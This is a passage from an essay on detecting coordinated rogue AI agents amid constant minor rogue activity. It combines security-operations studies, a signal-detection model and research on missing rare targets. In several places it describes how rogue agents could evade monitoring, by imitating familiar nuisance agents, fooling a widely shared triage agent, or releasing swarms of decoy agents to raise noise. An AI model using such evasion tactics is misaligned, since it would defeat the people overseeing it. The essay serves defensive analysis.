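The detector, which cost Target $1.6 million, came from FireEye, the firm that uncovered the SolarWinds operation seven years later. It raised an alarm, which Target's security staff in Bangalore passed to their colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The software could also have deleted the thieves' program automatically, but Target's team had turned this function off. Experts told Reuters that most of FireEye's customers did the same, because the software sometimes flagged harmless data as malware and stopped a company's email or web traffic, according to *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014). In a similar breach at Neiman Marcus, a chain of department stores, staff took almost 60,000 alarms for false positives and ignored them.

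Target had therefore disabled an automatic defence because of false alarms before the attack began. This supports the pessimists' argument better than the inaction in Minneapolis, which nobody outside the company has fully explained. Fatigue is a plausible reason, but the staff may instead have distrusted the detector because it was only months old, or misunderstood what Bangalore was telling them. In terms of the five steps of warning, collection and the first round of triage succeeded, but the process failed when one team had to act on another's judgement. Rogue AI defence would involve many such handovers, usually between organisations that know each other less well than two offices of one company.

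### When officials and the public stop being surprised

A warning shot is a limited AI incident that shows a larger danger and might prompt action against it. It is more likely to work if it is sudden, so that people experience it as a single event, and unexpected, so that they have to revise their beliefs. The Morris worm of 1988 was both sudden and unexpected, which helps explain why it led to a new institution within two weeks.

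Constant rogue activity would make it easier to dismiss a serious escalation as part of a trend. Suppose that rogue agents shut down one water utility in March, two in June and a small hospital in the autumn. If five utilities fail the following January, officials can describe the failures as a continuation of the trend and reuse their earlier press statements. The same five failures after years of quiet would probably dominate the news for weeks. If each step is small enough, no single incident may seem to require a change of policy, even if the total change over three years would have alarmed everyone if it had happened at once.

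People also react more to disruption of their own lives than to an attack's technical significance. In 2015 a cyberattack on Ukrainian energy companies cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours, which worried security specialists but made little lasting impression on other people. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's controls, but it caused petrol shortages across the south-eastern United States and prompted a White House response. A coordinated group of agents still collecting maintenance schedules would cause no such disruption.

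For a warning shot to lead to useful action, people must also accept that AI caused it, and officials need a workable response they can adopt while attention lasts. Years of minor incidents, however, would help with both. Investigators would have established methods for attributing an attack to rogue agents, and lawmakers would have had time to draft and debate remedies. Without that history, officials facing a first incident might spend the period of public alarm disputing whether AI was to blame. The pessimists are probably right that constant activity would make each incident less shocking, so defenders might have fewer chances to use their plans even though the plans would be better.

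Even strong public alarm might not lead to the response needed. After seeing rogue agents break into a power company, officials may decide that the country needs more AI for defence, and fund that instead of restricting the systems that escaped. Years of using defensive tools would make this response familiar, whether or not it suited a coordinated threat.

### How much of the failure is fatigue?

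The Illinois record is respectable for a small team when measured by attacks rather than alerts. Yang and colleagues also had the centre's reports on 227 true attacks between 2002 and 2022, and the team detected 66% of them on the day they began. That figure somewhat overstates the team's performance. The reports give a start time for only 123 of the attacks, and intrusions that went unnoticed for a long time may be the hardest to date. The reports also exclude attacks that nobody discovered.

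Eleven of the attacks happened in years for which the researchers also had alert data. The security team found seven of them through the monitoring software, usually on days when it raised tens of thousands of other alerts. In one case, a single alert out of 24,921 that day exposed someone using the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The team would probably have missed it if they had stopped paying attention to alerts.

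The other four cases were not visible in the network alerts. In each, the intruder had taken over a legitimate user's account, then stolen data, sent phishing emails or mined cryptocurrency. Users reported two of the cases, and the team learned of the other two through other tools and contacts, such as a mailing list for network administrators. The centre's researchers log in from all over the world, so an intruder with a valid password looks much like a researcher who is travelling. More analysts, or less tired ones, could not have found these cases in the alerts. The team needed another kind of sensor, for instance on the machines themselves.

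Kokulu and colleagues heard much the same from their 18 interviewees, none of whom regarded false positives as a major problem. Five were seriously concerned about the volume of unfiltered and unrelated alerts, but the most common complaint, from about 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers, was low visibility, meaning that the team did not know what devices were on the network or how they were connected. Alahmadi and colleagues set out partly to explain why these analysts seemed untroubled when others complained of 99% false positives. Their answer is that many analysts use "false positive" only for an alert that the tool got wrong, and do not count benign triggers.

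That resolves most of the contradiction, but interviews can understate the harm from constant alerts, because people used to dismissing them may sincerely report that they are no trouble.

The Illinois team did some of the learning that optimists predict. After one intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency, the team wrote a rule to detect mining, which produced the single alert that exposed the later case. Yang and colleagues also found that most failed attempts were scans and password guesses that followed predictable sequences, whereas in the last three attacks the affected machine set off a combination of alerts that was rare for the centre. Three cases are too few to build a detector on, but they suggest that analysts could find some attacks by looking for unusual combinations, even without reducing the total number of alerts.

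These attacks were spam, mining, data theft and scanning, not the kind of coordinated threat that matters for rogue AI, and most were detected because they were noisy. The data therefore show that a small team can give decent tactical warning under a heavy load when its sensors can see the attack. They are much weaker evidence about whether the team would have noticed a pattern spread thinly over several years and a dozen institutions. The investigations suggest it would have struggled to find the time. Of the attacks whose reports named the investigators, 65% needed more than one analyst, and in recent years the team took an average of 53 days to understand an attack after finding it.

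### Can automation clear the queue?

Automation can reduce the number of alerts people have to read, but still leave too many to examine carefully. In 2020 the Illinois centre introduced a system that automatically blocks any address that sets off certain alerts. It handled 44.9% of the alerts in the later period, and nearly all the attack attempts it stopped were scans. About 13,800 alerts a day remained. If all nine members of the team had worked an eight-hour shift every day and done nothing else, they would have had 19 seconds for each alert.

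Reducing the volume of alerts also removed useful information. When one address scans many machines, the monitoring software combines the events into a single alert and drops the list of targets. The researchers could recover that list only from records of every connection on the network, which the centre deletes after two years because they take up so much space. An analyst can block the scanner without the list, but someone looking for strategic warning might need it more than anything in the alert, since a choice of targets is often the first evidence of a plan.

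Besides blocking, AI agents can look up an alert's context and judge the alert. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported by employees as suspicious. In the trial, 167 professional analysts judged 25 emails each, some with the agent's help and some without. On emails that the agent had classified perfectly, analysts with its help would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as they would without it. When Bono assumed a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the gain was about threefold. In both cases, 83% of the gain came from never showing analysts the emails that the agent had cleared.

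Bono then tested what happens when the agent is wrong by labelling malicious emails as cleared by the agent and attaching a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. They more readily questioned the agent's verdict when it labelled an email malicious. Bono concludes that human checks on cleared emails add little, so the agent might as well close those cases itself. This is reasonable for phishing, because a missed email is one loss among many. With a coordinated threat, the agent's error might be the only one that mattered. If hundreds of organisations relied on the same agent, an intruder that had learned to look harmless to it could pass unnoticed in all of them.

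More demanding tests have produced both better and worse results. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false positives in two small collections of alerts. But half the alerts in one collection and five of the 35 in the other were real attacks, far higher proportions than one in 13,000. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) made the task more realistic in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* by giving AI agents a single alert and letting them decide what to search for in the network's records. They used 1,247 alerts from a simulated four-day attack, 225 of which were part of the attack. Five common agent designs missed between 40% and 70% of those 225.

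When a search returned no records, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts because they treated the empty result as evidence that nothing was wrong, a mistake familiar to anyone who has worked through a long queue. Asking an agent to check its own work made things worse. On review, one design corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into errors. The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides, with stronger evidence required to close an alert than to escalate it. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless ones. At that rate, the staff in Illinois would have received about 160 harmless alerts a day instead of 13,800.

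If that result held up in practice, it would remove much of the pessimists' case about volume. Defenders might not need a powerful model either, since a small open-weight one did almost as well in the same arrangement. But the test was easier than it looks. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated those two rules and closed everything else would have missed only five attack alerts, fewer than the three-agent system did. Only two alerts came from the stage when the intruder gained greater control of a machine. Tsegai and colleagues have shown that agents can stop dismissing alerts carelessly, but their sample contains very little of the rare and unfamiliar activity that a coordinated threat would produce.

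Evidence from daily work is so far limited to more modest tools. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security centre, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. They built an AI assistant that gathers the evidence for an alert and drafts a report, while a person makes the decision. When analysts tried it on a case, they reused its output in the closing report more than 90% of the time. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, judging by their own memory of how long the work used to take. The reuse rate shows that analysts found the drafts acceptable, but doesn't establish that the drafts were right. The assistant attached screenshots of its sources so that people could check them, and Banstola and colleagues believe this did more than accuracy alone to persuade analysts to adopt it.

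If managers allowed it, analysts could spend the time saved on routine cases investigating unusual ones, which would help with strategic warning. But managers could instead cut staff or have the same number of people monitor more systems. The centre also trained students, with 10 to 20 working as analysts at any time. Gathering evidence by hand is tedious, but it is how beginners learn what a normal network looks like. If assistants take over that work, endemic activity would produce fewer of the trained analysts the optimists are counting on.

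It is unclear how much analysts learn from their daily work. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts half an hour to judge six cases from the analysts' own centre. The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but they could give a valid explanation of what had set off the alarm in only 22 of those 60. In one case, involving ordinary traffic from software developers, eleven analysts gave the right answer but only one could explain it. Some confirmed that they had decided by whether the activity felt normal. Many complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's database of devices.

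Experience did not reliably help. One participant with more than ten years in computing gave some of the weakest reasons, while the three who gave the best reasons came from different backgrounds but all compared several sources and looked for related events. The study was small and the time limit tight, so participants may have known more than they wrote down. Still, the results fit the view that a heavy caseload trains analysts to recognise familiar things quickly. This helps with tactical warning but gives little protection against an agent that imitates a familiar nuisance. An analyst who cannot say why an alert is harmless will also find it hard to notice when the reason no longer applies, or to convince another organisation that this case is different.

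Automated systems could inherit the same weakness from analysts. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system called AACT that learns to close harmless alerts by imitating how analysts handled earlier ones, and that reportedly reduces their workload while missing few attacks. Such a system learns from analysts' verdicts, and Moosmann and colleagues found that most correct verdicts came without a sound reason. It would probably work well as long as rogue agents behaved as they had before. If a coordinated group then disguised itself as a familiar kind of rogue agent, the system would close the resulting alerts for the same reason analysts would have, but faster and in every organisation that had installed it.

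## How much skill must grow to offset more noise: a worked model

Optimists expect constant rogue activity to bring more and better-trained analysts, while pessimists expect the same few analysts to face a longer queue. A small model can show how much extra staff or skill would offset the extra events. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured them for rogue AI.

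### Sensitivity and threshold

The model uses signal detection theory, which grew out of the wartime problem of spotting aircraft on radar. The theory distinguishes sensitivity from threshold, which people easily confuse. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a detector or analyst tells the threat from background events. The threshold is how suspicious an event must look before someone acts on it.

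Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates the difference with a memory test. One person recognises 84% of the faces shown earlier but also claims to recognise 16% of new faces. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but claims to recognise half of the new ones. Both have a d′ of 2, and their scores differ because the second person says yes more readily.

Defenders can quickly change their threshold for raising an alarm without getting better at telling threats from noise. In May 1987, the crew of the USS Stark, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988, the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. McClelland (*Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, 2011) suggests that the Stark attack made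 commanders more willing to risk a false alarm. Defenders would get more hits without more false alarms only if they had a higher d′, which measures how well they tell threats from noise.

### Ten times the noise

Suppose that n background events occur each day and that a team can investigate c events a day. Each event has a suspicion score. Background scores follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for events from the coordinated threat follow the same curve shifted up by d′, so they are higher on average, but many are still lower than the highest background scores.

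The team investigates the highest scores. Its threshold, t, is the score that c background events exceed on an average day:

n(1 − Φ(t)) = c

Here Φ(t), read "phi of t", is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below t, so 1 − Φ(t) is the share above it. The hit rate is the chance that an event from the threat exceeds the same threshold:

1 − Φ(t − d′)

The model treats threat events as too rare to affect the threshold.

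A reasonable starting point is 1,000 events a day, the number of alerts that *From Hype to ROI* (2026) assumes for a large enterprise. If the team can investigate ten of them, or 1%, the threshold is 2.33. With a d′ of 2, the average threat event falls slightly below it, and 37% of threat events exceed it. If background events rise to 10,000 a day while staff and skill stay the same, the team can investigate only one event in a thousand, so the threshold rises to 3.09 and the hit rate falls to 14%.

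| Situation | n | c | d′ | t | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 2.33 | 37% |
| Ten times the noise | 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 3.09 | 14% |
| Same noise, ten times the staff | 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 2.33 | 37% |
| Same noise, more skill | 10,000 | 10 | 2.76 | 3.09 | 37% |
| Same noise, three times the staff and some more skill | 10,000 | 30 | 2.42 | 2.75 | 37% |

A rise in d′ from 2 to 2.76 is large but not absurd. With the threshold midway between the two groups, an analyst misjudges 16% of each group at a d′ of 2 and about 8% at 2.76, so training or better tools would have to roughly halve the error rate. If the team also tripled in size, cutting errors to about 11% would be enough. Each further tenfold increase in noise requires a slightly smaller gain in d′. Going from 10,000 events to 100,000 would require a d′ of 3.39, a gain of 0.63 instead of 0.76.

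The bell curve may make this look easier than it is, because it assumes that extremely suspicious background events are very rare. Wixted cautions that real data often don't fit two equal bell curves. Suppose one background event in a hundred looks exactly like the threat, for example because some harmless replicators also collect maintenance schedules. With 1,000 events a day there would be ten look-alikes, and the team could investigate them all. With 10,000 there would be a hundred, and the team could investigate at most a tenth of them. It would therefore catch at most a tenth of the threat's events, however good it became at dismissing everything else. To catch more, it would need a new kind of information that distinguished the threat from its look-alikes.

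The model also assumes that an analyst who investigates a threat event always recognises it. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) instead models analysts who recognise 90% of the real attacks they review. When they review every alert instead of about an eighth of them, false alarms almost disappear, but detection falls from 97% to 89% because the analysts wrongly dismiss some attacks. In this section's model, the same error rate would lower every hit rate by a tenth and leave the comparisons unchanged.

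A more detailed simulation found a similar loss from noise alone. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network, with 26 types of attack hidden among normal activity, and counted the attacks that detection software found while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. When the numbers of people and events grew tenfold, the share of attacks found by one of the better systems fell from 62% to 32%. Starting from 62% at 1,000 events a day, the bell-curve model also gives 32% after the same tenfold growth. The exact match is partly luck, because the simulated network recorded about 415,000 events a day, and with that figure the model gives a smaller drop, to 42%.

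### What the optimists would compare

Optimists would object that the starting point in the table is unrealistic. If rogue AI hardly ever appeared, nobody would pay for ten investigations a day, and analysts would have had little practice. A more realistic quiet world might have 1,000 background events, one investigation a day and a d′ of 1.5. Defenders there would catch 6% of the threat's events. In a noisy world with 10,000 background events, 100 investigations a day and a d′ of 2.5, they would catch 57%.

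This big difference depends on generous assumptions, since noise grows tenfold while staff grow a hundredfold. If skill stayed at 1.5 and only the staff grew, defenders in the noisy world would catch 20%. If skill rose to 2.5 but the team still managed one investigation a day, they would catch 11%. If staff kept pace with the noise, at ten investigations a day, and skill rose to 2.5, they would catch 28%. All of these beat the quiet world's 6%. The optimists' case therefore holds without the full hundredfold increase in staff, but it depends on the quiet world being badly prepared. Most of these noisy worlds would do worse than a quiet world with ten investigations a day and a d′ of 2.

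Pessimists and optimists therefore disagree about the model's inputs. Pessimists assume that n rises while c and d′ stay fixed, whereas optimists assume that all three rise together.

### From one flagged trace to a campaign

A coordinated threat would probably leave more than one trace. If it left ten, and each independently had a 14% chance of exceeding the threshold, the team would have a 77% chance of flagging at least one. But the traces may not be independent. If they came from ten copies of an agent using the same disguise, whatever hid one would tend to hide the rest, and the chance of flagging any would fall towards 14%.

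To recognise a campaign, somebody has to connect a flagged trace with traces found elsewhere, perhaps months apart and by other organisations. Suppose that this takes three flagged traces out of the ten. Ten times the noise lowers the hit rate from 37% to 14%, which reduces the chance of flagging at least three traces from 78% to 15%. The chance of flagging at least one falls only from 99% to 77%. In this respect, noise damages strategic warning more than tactical warning.

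Defenders can recover some of this loss by connecting weak signals before anyone decides what to investigate. Canale's software linked events involving the same person, device or program, so suspicion about one event raised suspicion about the others. Among attacks that crossed several kinds of system, linking raised the share found from 62% to 81%, with the same sensors and ten false alarms a day in both cases. It worked because the simulated company logged everything and knew which device belonged to whom. Twelve water utilities would not have such shared records unless they had agreed to create them.

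Statisticians have also shown that it is possible to detect a campaign without identifying any of its traces. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, study the same mathematical situation, a standard normal background with a few events shifted upward. Their method tests whether a collection of scores contains more high values than chance would produce. In one simulation, about a thousand scores in a million were shifted upward by 2. Most of that thousand could not be picked out individually, but the test clearly distinguished the collection from pure background. Their theory shows that when the shifted events are rarer or weaker still, no test can detect even their presence.

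Counting in this way could help with a campaign that left traces continually, say ten a day. In the noisy world, about ten background events, give or take three, would exceed the threshold of 3.09 each day. The campaign would add an average of 1.4, too few to notice in a single day's count, but after about seven weeks the total would be three standard deviations above normal. In the quiet world, with a threshold of 2.33, the campaign would add 3.7 a day and reach that point in about a week. The method also requires a very good baseline, because a 14% increase is easy to mistake for the arrival of a new kind of harmless agent, and endemic activity would keep producing new kinds.

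### Why most flagged events would still be minor

Even a skilled team would spend nearly all its time on events unrelated to a coordinated threat, because the base rate of such threats is low. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this problem in computer security with a hypothetical small installation that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, and a detector that catches every intrusion. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about a hundred false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real.

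Catching more intrusions hardly makes alarms more reliable. At the lower false-alarm rate, if a detector found only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real, compared with 66% for one that found them all. Only two events in 100,000 are intrusions, and a detector can raise a false alarm on any of the other 99,998. Axelsson concluded that a detector's limiting factor is its ability to suppress false alarms. Progress on this was slow. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still flagged about one harmless event in a hundred, and the best flagged one in a thousand.

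If rogue agents became common, real ones would cause a larger share of alarms, and the detector would look better by Axelsson's measure. But the base rate that matters for strategic warning, the share of incidents that are coordinated threats, would fall, because the number of coordinated threats would not rise with the number of nuisances.

In the model, if the threat leaves one event a day, the share of investigated events that belong to it is the hit rate divided by the hit rate plus c. This is about one in 19 in the optimists' quiet world and about one in 180 in their noisy, well-trained world. If the threat left one event a month instead, the share in the noisy world would be about one in 5,300. Analysts in the noisy world catch ten times as many of the threat's events as those in the quiet one, but their daily experience gives them even stronger grounds to expect the next case to be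 minor.

### Four questions for the evidence

The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to n, so extra noise doesn't lower the hit rate if investigations increase in proportion. Automation counts towards c if it investigates as well as a person would. But capacity can lag far behind noise, as it did at the computing centre in Illinois, where nine people once faced about 134,000 alerts a day.

In the model, d′ measures how well defenders separate a coordinated threat from everything else. Practice on ordinary agents might not improve it, because skill on common incidents may not carry over to rare ones. Canale tuned detection software on 16 types of attack and then tested it on ten types written later. The best system found 97% of the familiar attacks and 30% of the new ones. At an unchanged threshold, that drop is equivalent to lowering d′ by about 2.4, three times the gain needed to offset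 ten times the noise. Some of the new attacks may have been harder to detect, and software may generalise less well than people. But Axelsson reported the same pattern in tests for the Pentagon's research agency, where detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks.

The model assumes that the team investigates its hundredth minor case as carefully as its first. If analysts in the noisy, well-trained world properly examined only a third of the events they flagged, their hit rate would drop from 57% to 19%. Axelsson expected operators to lose faith in a detector if even half its alarms were false, but he was extrapolating from studies of places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Teams may also respond to noise by changing their tools. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how they permanently narrow detection rules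 to stop repeated alerts about harmless activity. A threat that later fits one of those exceptions never gets a suspicion score.

The model treats background events as independent of the threat, but a coordinated group could exploit them by waiting for a busy day or releasing a swarm of nuisance agents itself. If that raised the day's events from 1,000 to 10,000, the hit rate for the group's own traces would be 14% instead of 37%.

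## Do people miss or ignore rare threats when alarms are common?

The model in the previous section sets an analyst's threshold so that the team investigates as many of the most suspicious events as it has time for. People also adjust their thresholds to what they are used to seeing. Psychologists have measured this with simulated airport luggage and medical scans, and disaster researchers have studied a related question about storm warnings.

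The two groups have studied different failures. An analyst who reads a report about a television box and never notices the water utilities' maintenance schedules has missed the threat. Better detection would help the analyst, but it wouldn't help a utility manager who understands a warning about those schedules and ignores it, leaving the pumps connected.

### Rare targets among common ones

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task in which they searched a series of cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and they have replicated it many times, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence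 cancers*.

Misses of rare targets are usually explained by people giving up on each picture sooner and wanting stronger evidence before reporting a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention, which they measured in 60 volunteers. If they are right, regular minor incidents might help defenders by keeping them alert.

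In another experiment relevant to that hope, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner mixed a common target, which appeared in 44% of the pictures, with one that appeared in 10% and one that appeared in 1%.

| How often the target appeared | Missed when all targets were equally rare or common | Missed when the three kinds were mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 44–50% | 7% | 11% |
| 10% | 16% | 25% |
| 1% | 30% | 52% |

About half the pictures in the mixed experiment contained something to report, which gave volunteers frequent practice at finding targets and little reason to be bored. Yet they missed slightly more than half of the rarest targets, so the common ones clearly did little to help people spot them. The higher figures in the last column don't prove that common targets make rare ones harder to find, because looking for several things at once is harder in itself.

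This is a problem for the optimists because endemic rogue AI would resemble the mixed experiment. Analysts would find ordinary replicators every day and a coordinated group perhaps once in a career. The experiment suggests that people adjust to how often each kind of target appears, and that often finding one kind does not keep them ready for another.

Common targets can, however, help people find rare ones when the two are similar. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes later experiments in which Wolfe's group added common decoys to try to improve detection. Showing a water bottle on 44% of trials did not help people find a gun that appeared on 1%. But when the volunteers' task was to find any tool, a common tool did help them find a rare one. Practice at finding ordinary rogue agents might therefore help defenders find a coordinated group that installed and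 copied itself in the same way. They would find the television box but might still overlook the schedules on it, which would be unlike anything they see in their daily work.

The effect seems to grow as targets become rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect X-ray images of luggage. Of 78 forbidden items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each halving of an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

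Part of this loss may come from unfamiliarity, since a player who has encountered an item only twice hardly knows what it looks like. AI defenders would have the same problem, because the coordinated threat would also be unfamiliar. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *It's relatively easy to spot water bottles in airport scanners*, Mitroff and Biggs suspect that professional screeners become good at catching water bottles and pocket knives but miss rarer and more dangerous objects, though they tested no professionals.

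Other researchers have also found that people miss rare targets, and training seems to offer little protection. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also missed fake identity documents when fakes were rare.

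In the same analysis, people raised their threshold a great deal when targets were rare, but their sensitivity, d′, showed no consistent change. Small studies reported larger threshold shifts than big ones, a common sign that less striking results went unpublished, so the true shift is probably smaller than the average. The finding is still partly good news for defenders, because people can usually lower a threshold faster than they can acquire a skill.

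The previous section's model shows how much such a shift could reduce detection. At its starting point, a team with a d′ of 2 investigates ten of 1,000 events a day and catches 37% of the threat's events. If years of minor cases led the analysts to raise their threshold for investigating by half a standard deviation, they would catch only 20%, even though neither the noise nor their skill had changed. They would investigate about two background events a day and have time for eight more.

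These experiments are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. In most of them, targets appeared 2–5% of the time, far more often than a coordinated threat would. The volunteers also worked alone and judged each picture within seconds, whereas a security analyst can search records, ask a colleague or come back to a case the next day.

### How the idea of a threat changes with its frequency

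Rarity can also have the opposite effect and make people too quick to see threats. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed volunteers 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some volunteers, who began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple.

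The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rare, volunteers started to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In the dot experiments, the shift persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they paid them to be consistent.

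Wolfe's volunteers became slower to report rare things, which seems to contradict what Levari and colleagues found. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the difference to whether people learn if their answers were right. They repeated the dot experiment with 51 people and cut the share of blue dots from half to a tenth. The same people became stricter about what counted as blue when they got feedback after every answer, and looser when they got none.

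Lyu and colleagues suggest that when targets become rare, people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they say yes less often. They think people without feedback notice only that they keep saying no and begin to suspect they are missing something. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar split when volunteers searched for a letter T among Ls. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 who received none raised more false alarms, and their misses did not reliably increase.

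If low-level rogue AI activity were constant, analysts would regularly learn that agents they had suspected were harmless, which should make them require more evidence before calling an agent rogue. With little such activity, they would seldom find out whether their suspicions were right, and they might start to suspect rogue AI whenever a program misbehaves. That would produce false alarms, but it would also make them more likely to look closely at the first signs of a serious threat.

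Analysts in the noisy world would also learn more about their false alarms than about their misses. An analyst who escalates a harmless case hears about it from an annoyed colleague, but one who closes a case that belonged to a coordinated group may not find out for months, if ever. Volunteers in the laboratory studies at least learned about their misses. Analysts who hear only about false alarms would probably raise their threshold for escalating a case further.

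Levari and colleagues also ran the dot experiment in reverse. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue. The researchers tested this only with colours, but if it holds for security incidents, a rise in rogue activity would narrow people's idea of what deserves a report. For example, a company might be alarmed today by an office assistant program that copies files it doesn't need, but after a few years of agents breaking in from outside, it might regard the program as badly configured.

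### Planted threats and similarity search

Airports already try to counteract the rarity of real threats by testing screeners with fake ones. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require the system, and warn that images with visible flaws may make it less effective.

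In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the principle on students searching for letters. In their first experiment, one display in ten contained the target, and the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with known targets into 250 ordinary ones. Students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68% to about 76%.

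The gain depended heavily on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking helped explain this by showing that students looked first at shapes resembling the targets planted most often. Planted targets worked even without feedback, which suggests that they help mainly by making a target seem more common.

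Chen and Howe tested whether one person working with planted targets could replace the two radiologists who check each mammogram in Australia, and their results were less encouraging. Volunteers searched for simulated tumours that appeared in 4% of the images, and planted targets raised the share of images with a target to 44%. The volunteers then found more tumours but raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report a tumour but no better at telling tumours from harmless spots. In a version of the test with letters, volunteers working with planted targets took 23 seconds to declare an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds when two people shared the checking. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

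Which of these results applies matters to defenders, because a team that already has too many alerts cannot handle the extra ones a lower threshold would produce. Becker and colleagues could not settle the question because their students raised too few false alarms to calculate d′.

Evidence from real screeners is promising but limited. Becker and colleagues cite earlier research in which airports with threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it, but the US government keeps its performance data secret. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which trained agents examined five sets of bags, only the fourth of which contained many threats. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. But Chen and Howe note that such gains can fade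 within a few dozen images, so airports would have to keep planting fake threats.

Most other remedies have done worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven, including working in pairs and slowing people down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. Rewards may help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned them more than others, although frequency still influenced them more than reward did. Security centres that count closed tickets do roughly the opposite, because a serious threat counts no more than a routine alert.

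A national centre for rogue AI could plant fake traces of a coordinated group in its analysts' queue. Endemic activity would make this easier, because the centre could copy real agents and hide the test among many ordinary cases. But the centre would have to guess what a coordinated threat looks like, and the experiment with T and O suggests that analysts would get no better at finding one that didn't match the guess. Becker and colleagues think that planting varied examples might prepare people to spot a whole category, such as weapons in general, but they have not tested this.

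Another remedy is to change the question searchers are asked. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues asked volunteers to pick the item that most resembled the target in every display, whether or not a target was there. In three experiments with about 40 people each, they found a strong low-prevalence effect under normal instructions but could not detect one under this "similarity search".

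The drawback is that people select something every time, which at an airport would mean opening every bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to fix this by adding a second step, where people decided whether the item they had picked was a target. Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect then returned.

Security teams could still use the first step. Every morning, a team could investigate the ten cases that look most like part of a larger operation, even if none seemed alarming. A run of minor cases would not raise the threshold for investigation, because the team would always investigate ten. Someone would still have to decide after each investigation whether the case was serious, and years of minor cases could bias that decision.

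### Tornado and hurricane warnings

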